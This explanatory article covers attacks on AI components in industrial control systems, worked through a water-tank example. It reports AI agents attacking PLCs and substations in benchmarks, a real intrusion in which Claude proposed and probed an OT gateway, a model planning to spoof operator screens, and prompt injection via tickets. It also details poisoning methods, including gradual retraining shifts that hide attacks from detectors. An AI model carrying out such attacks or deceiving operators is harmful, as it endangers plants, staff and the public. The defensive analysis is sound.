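# Security of AI decision components in industrial control systems

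## How a plant is controlled and where AI makes decisions

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. It consists mainly of industrial control systems, which run water works, power grids, refineries and factories. Most of the software in these systems follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, but AI also has a long history in the field. A position paper from the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2025) traces that history from early expert systems and fuzzy logic to generative AI. Some plants now have an AI decision component, which is a learned model or AI agent whose output is a recommendation to an operator or a command to the plant. An attacker who corrupts the data, readings or text that reach this component may be able to make its decisions harm the plant. The amount of harm depends on the equipment around the component.

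### The control loop

One example is a water tank with a floor area of 20 square metres. A pump fills it, customers draw water from it, and it overflows when the level reaches 4.0 m. The operator wants to keep the level at 3.0 m.

A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. The PLC compares the reading with the setpoint, which is the target level, here 3.0 m. It speeds up the pump if the reading is too low and slows it down if the reading is too high. The pump is the actuator, the device that changes the physical process. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats.

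Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds back into the next one. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts it with an open loop, which follows established settings, and with manual mode, in which people do all the controlling. Loops can also be nested, with one supplying the setpoint for the next, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. A learned model can therefore control a pump without being connected to it, by choosing the setpoint that the PLC then follows.

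### Supervision and protection

A PLC usually controls one process or machine. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software sits a level above, gathering readings from a plant or network and letting operators send commands. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as needed. SCADA suits equipment spread over long distances, as in pipelines, power grids and water networks. A refinery or chemical plant on a single site more often has a distributed control system (DCS), which supervises many local controllers.

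Operators work at a screen called the human-machine interface, which shows the current state of the process and its recent history. They use it to change setpoints and adjust the controllers. A database called the historian stores the plant's past readings. These readings have long been useful for reports and fault-finding, and they now often serve as training data for AI.

Hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate system with its own sensors and logic that brings the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. An automatic protective shutdown of one machine or a whole process is called a trip. Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level, which specifies how reliably it must work.

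An SIS is valuable because it is independent of the ordinary controls and should keep working when they fail. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from everything else, with no network connection. NIST notes that some modern designs let the safety and control systems communicate, and that a single device may even combine them. The link gives operators information about the safety system, but it also adds a path that the plant's defenders have to protect.

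In the tank, this layer is a single high-level switch at 3.8 m, with its own sensing element and wiring to the pump. When the water reaches the switch, the pump stops, whatever the PLC is commanding.

### Why safety and availability come first

Office security teams mainly protect information, so confidentiality is a high priority. According to NIST, security for operational technology (OT) usually puts integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, but safety is the overriding concern, and any security measure that impairs it is unacceptable.

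The physical process explains this order. Many plants run continuously, and their operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Rebooting a machine, which is routine in an office, may halt production or leave a process without control. OT equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and older devices may lack the memory or processing power for encryption and error logging. Both the vendor and the plant need to test a security update thoroughly before anyone installs it.

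An AI component is subject to the same operating constraints as the rest of the control system. When an office team suspects that an attacker controls a server, it can usually disconnect the machine and investigate. A plant team that disconnects a controller needs something else to control the process in the meantime. NIST recommends designs that degrade in steps, from full automation to emergency operation, in which operators do more, and then to manual operation. A plant can follow these steps after an attack on its AI only if it has kept a conventional controller or people with the skill to run the process by hand. Retraining is also awkward because every new version of a model is a software change, and OT change procedures assume that such changes are infrequent and well tested.

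The standard guidance is not yet up to date. On 22 January, NIST (2026) called for comments on a revision of its OT guide, proposing new or expanded guidance on technologies including AI and machine learning.

### Where the joint guidance places AI

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the official document that deals most directly with the subject. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary. Under its four principles, owners and operators of critical infrastructure should understand AI, consider whether a particular use in OT is justified, establish governance and testing,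 and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It covers machine learning, large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) and AI agents, although the agencies think the advice may also help with older statistical methods.

The agencies sort AI uses by the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that arranges a company's equipment in levels from the physical process up to the business offices. The table gives their examples.

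| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operators' screens | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
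| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office and business systems | LLMs and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Predictive models thus typically belong at levels 0 to 3, close to the process, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. LLMs call for caution partly because they can produce plausible but false answers. CISA and its partners conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also prefer that the plant push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the control network. The Purdue levels describe a plant by function. For security, engineers also group equipment into zones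 and communication channels into conduits, based on shared security requirements.

Suppliers now embed AI in SCADA and distributed control systems, as Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes, and at least one commercial product brings language models into the control room at level 2. Some learned controllers adjust the process themselves, going well beyond the alerts and recommendations that the agencies list for levels 2 and 3.

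### Advice, approval and action

The Purdue level of an AI component tells a defender where it sits, but not what it may do. Its authority can take three forms:

- **Advice.** The AI displays a forecast or recommendation. An operator who agrees with it makes the change through the ordinary controls.
- **Approval.** The AI prepares a specific change, and the plant carries it out once a person has confirmed it.
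- **Action.** The AI sends commands itself, within limits that engineers have fixed in advance.

Evonik Oxeno, a German producer of chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, uses AI to advise operators at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results, because the original simulations were too slow to use during operation. The models read current process data and, within seconds, recommend an energy-saving way to run the plant. Evonik said in November 2026 that the recommendation appears on a dashboard and the operator makes the final decision. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. Because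 this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the plant could account for part of the saving.

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant also advises, but its main output is warnings. It combines a site's past data with live readings. NCNONLINE's *Honeywell Unveils Commercial Launch of AI-Powered Control Room Assistant Following Successful Pilot* explains that it uses language models to alert operators to developing problems. TotalEnergies is piloting it at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on the delayed coking unit, which turns heavy oil residue into lighter products and coke. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that, in preliminary results, the assistant forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. Five events are far too few to show how often it misses a problem or raises a false warning. The 12 minutes still matter, because an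 operator who trusts the forecast will act on it before any conventional alarm has confirmed it.

Under approval, the AI prepares a change and a person confirms it before it reaches the equipment, which saves that person the work of preparing it. In Food Engineering, Mike Carr of the security company Xona Systems recommends that manufacturers isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and require human approval of any change the tools recommend for critical infrastructure. A system can move between advice, approval and action as a project matures. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik Oxeno is developing automatic transfer of model results to its control systems. This would move the system from advice to approval if a person had to confirm the results, or to action if no confirmation were required.

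How well a human check works depends on the operator's skill and attention. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety-related information that the AI has also missed. They suggest training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or their own senses. If an operator approves every proposal without such checks, an attacker who manipulates the AI has almost as much influence over the plant as if the AI were connected directly to its controls.

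The clearest example of AI acting directly on a plant is at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, owned by the oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced in late October that several AI agents were directly controlling the plant's acid gas removal, the stage that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas with a chemical solvent. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which they tried actions and received a score for the results. Yokogawa first trained and tested them on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. In the initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less solvent and steam and about 5% less electricity, and it needed far fewer manual interventions.

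The agents at Fadhili work through the plant's existing control system. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the safety and interlock functions remained intact. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an unsafe action, such as starting a pump against a closed valve. Keeping these functions separate from the AI is the main protection against a bad command. Testing in simulation protects less well against an attacker because it covers only the disturbances that engineers thought to include. Yokogawa claims only that such AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

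At Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, the petrochemical company Borouge has tried a broader form of autonomy. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026), a report by the Emirates news agency, says that Borouge completed a proof of concept in a live production environment in January, after trials in 2025. The published figures, such as 20% less downtime, are estimates of potential gains. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the platform behind the trial, Experion Cognition, which makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Its agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. This requires more care than saving steam, because a wrong action during an upset can make it worse.

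CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that actively controls a plant, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. They recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control. When AI updates the control logic, they recommend using safety limits or readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person must step in.

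A research rig at Texas A&M University divides control between a server and a PLC. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rig's three connected fluid loops, in which electric heaters of up to 15.7 kilowatts stand in for nuclear fuel. A neural network forecasts the rig's state and the control actions needed to meet a given demand. A language model turns sensor data and simulation results into advice for operators. The server handles the more complex decisions in a 100-millisecond control cycle, while the PLC handles the essential safety interlocks and the low-level control of each device.

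### The tank under AI control

Suppose the water company adds a learned controller to the tank. It runs on a server beside the SCADA software at level 2, reads the current water level, and uses the historian's record of past demand to anticipate the morning and evening peaks. It is meant to hold the water level at 3.0 m, and it acts without human approval. It may change only the speed of the inlet pump, which it does by sending commands to the PLC. The company retrains it from time to time on data from the historian.

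The AI controller, the PLC and the operator's screen all depend on the same level sensor. The high-level switch at 3.8 m doesn't depend on that sensor, and the AI has no connection to the switch.

The level changes at a rate equal to the difference between inflow and outflow, divided by the floor area:

rate of change of level = (inflow − outflow) / 20 m²

At 3.0 m the tank holds 60 cubic metres. Another 16 cubic metres bring the water to the switch, and 4 more bring it to the overflow. If the AI runs the pump so hard that inflow exceeds outflow by 20 cubic metres an hour, the level rises by 1 m an hour. The water reaches the switch after 48 minutes. If the switch fails, the tank overflows 12 minutes later.

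The switch protects only against overfilling. It will not trip if the AI slows the pump so much that the tank runs empty and customers lose their water supply.

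## Who might attack an industrial AI system, and through what

To protect its tank, the water company first needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. The learned controller gives attackers more targets than a PLC alone. To make a PLC act wrongly, an attacker has to change its program, settings or readings. The learned controller also depends on years of historian data and a supplier's software, and a language model depends on every document it is given.

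The people who attack plants differ widely in skill. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) cites two attacks that took great expertise. Stuxnet destroyed uranium centrifuges by manipulating their PLCs, and Triton attacked safety instrumented systems. Ordinary criminals want a ransom and may reach a plant almost by accident. Darktrace's *How Conti ransomware took down operational technology* describes a wider ransomware attack that also took over a data historian and an operator's screen. Attackers can also be employees, contractors or suppliers, who already have access that outsiders would need to steal.

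In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and knocked a UK gas-turbine plant offline for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

### Points of entry

The table lists the places where an attacker could interfere with an AI decision component or with the equipment around it.

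| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Field sensors and their links | Physical access to a sensor, or a position on the network between sensor and controller | False readings for everything that relies on the sensor |
| Historian and retraining pipeline | An account that can change stored data, or control of the machine that prepares it for training | A lasting fault in the next version of the model; with read access only, knowledge of how the plant behaves |
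| Documents and tickets that a language model reads | A way to place text where the model will read it | Influence over the model's advice, and over its actions if it can take any |
| The model's supplier and updates | Control of the supplier's systems or of the update channel | An altered model or program at every customer that installs it |
| The operator's screen | Access to the SCADA server or the operator's workstation | The ability to hide the plant's real state or make a bad proposal look harmless |
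| The command path | Network access to the PLC, or control of a machine whose commands it accepts | Direct influence over the equipment, with no need to deceive the AI |

A false sensor reading can take effect within one control cycle. The tank's AI controller, PLC and operator share one sensor, so a false reading misleads all three. Chigullapally and colleagues note that many connected sensors and gateways come with default passwords and little built-in security. Plants also postpone updates that would force them to halt production.

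Tampering with the historian takes longer to have an effect, because the model doesn't change until the company next retrains it. The fault then stays in the model after the intruder has gone. CISA and its partners warn that pooling operational data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage, so even read-only access is useful to an intruder. The Conti infection shows that criminals with no special interest in industrial processes can reach a historian. Ransomware locks files rather than subtly altering them, but an intruder who can lock a database may also be able to edit it.

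Attacks through text often require the least access. A contractor who can file a maintenance ticket may be able to use it to give instructions to a language model without logging in to the control network. A supplier is usually harder to compromise, but one altered update can reach all its customers. Those customers would also struggle to notice the change, because engineers can't read a neural network's weights the way they read a PLC program.

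The operator's screen and the command path lie outside the model. An attacker who can already write to the PLC has little reason to deceive the AI as well. Attacking the AI makes more sense for someone who can reach its inputs but not the PLC, or who wants the damage to look like the model's own mistake. The server that runs the AI is also a useful route to the PLC, because the PLC already accepts its commands.

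### What attackers want

An attacker who wants to cause damage has to get past the plant's protection. The high-level switch stops the pump at 3.8 m, so to make the tank overflow, the attacker would have to corrupt the AI controller and also disable the switch, or happen to find it broken.

An attacker can more easily cause lost production, since the switch doesn't stop the tank from running empty. In a factory or refinery, an attacker with the same goal might push products out of specification or make a process waste energy, and staff could take weeks to notice.

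Some attackers may try to cause needless trips. They could make the AI overfill the tank until the switch stops the pump, then repeat this whenever the operator restarts it. Each trip is safe, but the interruptions cost money and wear down the staff. CISA and its partners list false alarms from AI among the risks in OT because they distract operators and can lead to further human error. After many needless trips, operators may also be slow to believe that a later one is real.

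Concealment usually serves another goal. An attacker who keeps the displayed level at 3.0 m while the real level falls gains time and may mislead investigators afterwards.

### How much attackers need to know

Security researchers commonly describe an attacker's knowledge as none, partial or full. An attacker with no knowledge of the tank or its model can still disrupt communications or send implausible readings, which will probably cause an alarm or a trip. An attacker with partial knowledge might have some historian data and a rough idea of the type of model, which is enough to build an imitation and practise on it. An attacker with full knowledge knows the model, its training data, its limits and the plant's protection settings. Studies that assume full knowledge are more useful for judging how bad an attack could be than how likely it is.

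An attacker needs little knowledge to cause a needless trip, because crossing any one limit is enough. To cause lasting damage, the attacker needs to know far more, enough to avoid or defeat every protective function that would otherwise end the attack.

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as attackers to measure how much knowledge helps an attacker. They connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes, including a single tank and a heated process. Each agent could already reach the PLC over the network. It received a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited feedback, but no details of the PLC's protocol, its program or the location of its data. To succeed, the agent had to hold the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

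Five language models made 240 attempts in total and succeeded in 75 (31.3%). GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts. Of the failures, 98 ended before the agent obtained any valid data from the PLC. In another 62, the agent changed a value that the control loop used but couldn't sustain the harmful state, so making a process misbehave is a different skill from getting into its controller.

Extra information helped the agents control the process. In 90 matched pairs of runs, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents additional physical measurements and details of the control loop's state. Among agents that had changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. A historian holds similar information, which is a reason to restrict read access to it as well as write access.

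Unfamiliar equipment gave only temporary protection. When all four processes ran on a software PLC with one common protocol, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the commercial PLCs. On the commercial PLCs, 141 of the 142 agents that read data also wrote some. The researchers had deliberately left these laboratory controllers writable, so a well-configured plant should be better protected.

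Protective limits also left room for harm. In the single-tank process, the agents' goal was to keep the level above 85%, but automatic recovery started only at 90%. Of the 34 runs in which an agent changed a relevant value, 25 succeeded. The water company's tank has a similar gap. An attacker who knows about the switch could hold the water at 3.7 m, leaving only 2 cubic metres of space below the switch. If inflow then exceeded outflow by 20 cubic metres an hour, the pump would trip after 6 minutes, instead of the 48 minutes it would take from the normal level.

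PLCBench had no human operators to intervene and no real process equipment to damage. It targeted conventional control programs, so the results show what an attacker can do through the command path, but not how well the same agents could corrupt a learned controller.

### ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS

Defenders often describe attacks with catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK for ICS covers what attackers do inside industrial control systems, grouped by purpose, such as discovering equipment, evading detection or causing a physical impact. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) uses it to classify attacks on electrical substations. For example, the paper classifies forcing a circuit breaker open as manipulation of control, and changing a protective relay's threshold as loss of protection. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, including poisoning and prompt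 injection.

An attack on the tank's AI could combine techniques from ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS. For example, an intruder could break into the historian, alter the demand records and wait for the company to retrain its model, which then lets the tank run dry every evening. ATT&CK for ICS describes the break-in and the loss of supply well, while ATLAS describes the corruption of the training data that connects them. A defender who uses only ATT&CK for ICS may leave the retraining pipeline out of the threat model, and one who uses only ATLAS may stop at the model's wrong output without checking whether the PLC or the high-level switch would prevent harm.

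### How AI has changed attackers' skills

Until recently, an intruder in a company's office network often needed an OT specialist to recognise the plant's systems and know what to do with them. An intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, shows how AI can supply some of that expertise. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, which sells OT security, draws on more than 350 files that the unknown attacker left behind, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The wider campaign ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, also compromised 11 government organisations.

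The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026, using Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT. While exploring the network, Claude found a server that linked the office to industrial systems, identified it as important and proposed it as a target. Claude then tried to get into the server through automated password guessing, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the OT network.

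Dragos concludes that AI made OT more visible to an intruder but supplied no new way to attack it. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, similarly concludes that more people can now attempt such attacks, although the attacks are neither autonomous nor highly sophisticated. The attacker in this one case got no further than a login page, so the case is little evidence of what they could have done beyond it.

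The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested that next stage in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. An isolated network there imitated a factory, with real controllers, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm published the results on 6 October and used two advanced models that it declined to name. The models had information about the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. A person had to approve each exploit and each action with a physical effect.

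The models achieved all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from the first breach of the network's outer defences to actions in the control zone. In other runs, models moved the robotic arm and took over the operators' display. One model found a SCADA gateway with live, authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC it had identified. An AI controller's server poses a similar risk if it has standing permission to command many machines.

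Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed or blocked certain actions, one controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start. The models often found another way to proceed. Help Net Security points out that they mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, but worked much faster.

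*The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives good reasons not to generalise too far from the test. Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment, and nobody has independently replicated the test. One model inferred that it could make the operators' screens show false information while it sent commands to the controllers, but the test didn't demonstrate that this would deceive a real operator.

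CritBench shows in more detail where models struggle, though it tested older models. Its 81 tasks are based on digital substations, where the power grid switches lines and changes voltages. Thirty tasks use configuration files, 30 use recorded network traffic and 21 require the model to interact with emulated devices. The best of the five models, GPT-5.1, scored 86.4% overall, while the smallest, GPT-5 nano, scored 43.3%. The models read files well but often failed to change the state of a live device, for instance because they tried to write to read-only values.

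Better tools removed much of this difficulty. Keppler and colleagues gave the models ready-made functions for communicating with substation equipment, and GPT-5.1's score on the live tasks rose from 60.1% to 98.1%. The score of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that anyone can download, rose from 25.5% to 82.4%. This fits the view in Booz Allen's earlier report on attacks by AI, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), that the risk increasingly comes from the whole system of model, tools and autonomy. However, emulated devices lack the manufacturers' own software, so success on them may not carry over to a real relay.

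Planning an attack is different from carrying it out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes how the security company Frenos tested ten models using simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, while the best open-weight model did so in 36.2%. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. The gap between commercial and open-weight models suggests that commercial providers can still hinder some attackers by refusing them service, although the Monterrey attacker used commercial models throughout.

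The newest results concern office networks, where the Monterrey intrusion began. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models tried to take over a well-defended simulated company. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The simulated company had no OT or human defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, the improvement between model generations implies that PLCBench and CritBench, which tested older models, understate what an attacker can now do.

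For the tank, this means the company shouldn't rely on attackers not understanding water systems. A person with little OT training can now get help finding the historian, interpreting its data and working out which PLC runs the pump. Advice doesn't remove the need to steal passwords or gain physical access, though, and it doesn't disable the independent switch.

### Attack, error and drift

In the Monterrey intrusion and all these tests, AI was the attacker's tool. None of the accounts from Dragos, WaterISAC or Help Net Security describes an attack on an AI decision component in a working plant. This absence is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since few plants have let AI control a process for long and a successful attack may look like an ordinary malfunction.

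If the AI controller starts letting the tank run low every evening, the operator cannot tell the cause from the low level alone. The model may have made a bad forecast, as any model sometimes does. It may have drifted, meaning that conditions have changed since its training, perhaps because a new housing estate has increased demand. The level sensor may be dirty. Or an attacker may have altered the readings, the training data or the model.

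CISA and its partners add that it can be hard to tell how a model reached a decision, which makes errors harder to diagnose and recovery slower. Staff therefore need evidence from outside the model. If a hand measurement disagrees with the sensor, the sensor reading is wrong, though the cause could be dirt or an attacker. If the historian's records differ from a protected backup, someone or something has changed them. An update is also suspicious if its digital fingerprint doesn't match the supplier's, but a match proves little if the attacker controlled the supplier.

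The company can return the pump to conventional control and keep the records for investigation without first determining the cause. The cause matters more when engineers decide how to repair the model. They usually correct drift by retraining on recent data, but if an attacker has altered that data, retraining builds the attacker's changes into the new model.

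## Poisoned training data

Training data passes through many machines and hands before a model learns from it. Poisoning means corrupting that data.

### From sensor to model

A level sensor in a water company's tank sends readings to the PLC, the SCADA software collects them, and the historian stores them. Months later, an engineer exports a stretch of records, removes faulty rows and known incidents, and trains a model on the rest. The company then puts the model into service.

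False records can enter at each step. The historian stores a falsified sensor reading as if it were genuine, and an intruder with an account on it can edit readings long after the event. Mistakes as well as attacks can corrupt the export. Records of an attack can end up in an archive of normal operation because nobody labelled them, because the logged time of the incident doesn't match the sensor data, or because someone merged files carelessly (Ozbek, Ojo et al., *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, 2026).

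The vendor is another possible source of attack. Vendors often train monitoring models on a customer's process data, and Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that a malicious or compromised vendor has full control over the resulting model.

Changing stored data has no effect on the running process, so operators see nothing unusual. Falsifying a sensor is riskier for the attacker because the PLC also reacts to the false reading.

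### Detectors that learn only from normal operation

Most research on poisoning in industrial plants concerns anomaly detectors, which learn what a plant's normal readings look like and warn operators when a new reading differs too much from them. Engineers usually train these detectors only on data from normal operation, because plants have plenty of it and few recordings of attacks.

This makes it important to label records as "normal" correctly. Suppose an intruder once slowed the tank's pump until the water fell to 0.5 m, and nobody marked the incident. A detector trained on those records would have an almost empty tank and a slow pump among its examples of normal operation, and it may not raise an alarm if the same thing happens again.

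Researchers often test such detectors on data from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) describes the plant's six-stage process, in which each stage has its own PLC. The dataset records 51 sensor and actuator values every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. Some attacks falsify a water level reading so that the controls overflow or drain a tank.

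### Eleven detectors on contaminated data

Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT records and contaminated the training data in three ways. In random injection, they added randomly chosen attack records and treated them as normal. In similarity-targeted injection, they added the attack records closest to the plant's average normal state. In feature-noise injection, they added small random errors to some of the normal records. Contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set. For most detectors, 1% is about 2,800 one-second records, or 46 minutes of data.

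The table shows two measures. The false-negative rate is the share of attack records that a detector misses. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attack records detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. The last column gives the largest fall in F1 under any type and amount of contamination.

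| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest F1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Local density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Variation in the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 |
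| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a single record | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after reducing the data to its main patterns | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 |
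| Histogram-based detector | Rarity of each value, one sensor at a time | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from clusters of training records | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating the record by random splits | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre that ignores extreme records | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 |

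Random injection did the most harm. At 1% injection, F1 fell from 0.848 to about 0.335 for nearest neighbours, from 0.874 to 0.305 for the angle-based detector, from 0.876 to 0.398 for the local outlier factor and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. The simple autoencoder's F1 fell more slowly, to about 0.566 at 10%. The false-negative rates of the three neighbour-based detectors exceeded roughly 0.70 in at least one setting. The LSTM autoencoder's rate also rose to a worrying level, though not as far. The isolation forest's rate stayed fairly stable, and those of PCA, the SVM and the histogram-based detector remained comparatively low.

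Much of the difference comes from how each detector works. The nearest-neighbour detector compares each reading only with its fifth-nearest training record. Five mislabelled records of an attack can therefore make similar readings look normal, however many genuine records the training set contains. PCA and the histogram-based detector summarise the whole dataset, so a small addition changes them little.

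The five detectors with the best clean scores lost between 0.302 and 0.674, while the other six lost at most 0.182. Clean accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of robustness. A likely reason is that a detector flexible enough to learn the fine details of normal operation can also learn those of an attack labelled as normal.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage at low levels but badly degraded the neighbour-based detectors at 10%. Feature noise had little effect, but that result covers only small, random errors of one size. An attacker would be more likely to push readings consistently in one direction.

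The experiment may exaggerate the danger because Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder. The injected records could therefore include a near-copy of a test record, taken seconds earlier in the same attack. An attacker whose next attack differs from the recorded one would gain less. The experiment also understates the danger in some ways, because the researchers did not optimise the injected records to do damage and gave every detector clean, labelled data for setting its alarm threshold. All the results come from one small plant, and the researchers tuned some detectors more thoroughly than others.

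### Shifting the baseline through retraining

If a company trains a detector only once, an attacker has to corrupt the data before that training. Many plants retrain their detectors periodically to correct for drift. Each retraining gives the attacker another chance, so the attacker can corrupt the data gradually over several rounds.

A detector for the tank might learn a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5 m and tolerate readings up to 0.1 m outside it. An attacker who controls the level sensor could then report 2.4 m without raising an alarm. Once the company retrains the detector on that data, the attacker can report 2.3 m. After ten rounds, a reading of 1.5 m passes as normal, and the attacker can report it while the tank fills.

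Kravchik and Shabtai tested whether an actual detector could be misled in this way. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The threshold was 0.2 times the width of a sensor's normal range. The attacker knew everything about the detector and its retraining schedule. However, the PLC received the same false readings as the detector, and the plant retrained the detector only on data that had raised no alarm.

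The detector was hard to corrupt. Of ten SWaT attacks, six could not be hidden, and the other four worked only at a reduced size. One of those four needed no poisoning because its reduced version was already below the detection threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these four attacks, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped the fourth.

Kravchik and Shabtai give several reasons why it was hard to train the detector to accept large anomalies. Many of the attacks went far beyond anything in the training data. In one, the false level reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. The physics of the plant also ties the readings together, so a false level has to agree with the flow into the tank. Finally, the network was small, so changing it enough to accept the attack also changed its treatment of normal data and caused false alarms. The imagined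 detector in the tank example reads only one number and has no such constraints.

The follow-up study *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) simulated seven of the SWaT attacks and gave the autoencoder three or four related signals. A simple method that moved the data step by step from normal readings towards the planned attack hid six of the seven attacks at every tested window length (the number of consecutive readings that the model processes together). The remaining attack slowly lowered a level reading to make a tank overflow. It was easy to hide at the 0.2 threshold, but at 0.1 the method hid it only with the shortest window.

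The two papers differ in how they scaled the data, retrained the model and constructed the attacks, so it isn't clear which difference made poisoning easier. Together they show that an autoencoder's resistance to poisoning depends heavily on its settings. Time also limits the attacker, because hiding a large attack on artificial signals often took several times as much poisoned data as original training data, and a long campaign gives operators more opportunity to notice.

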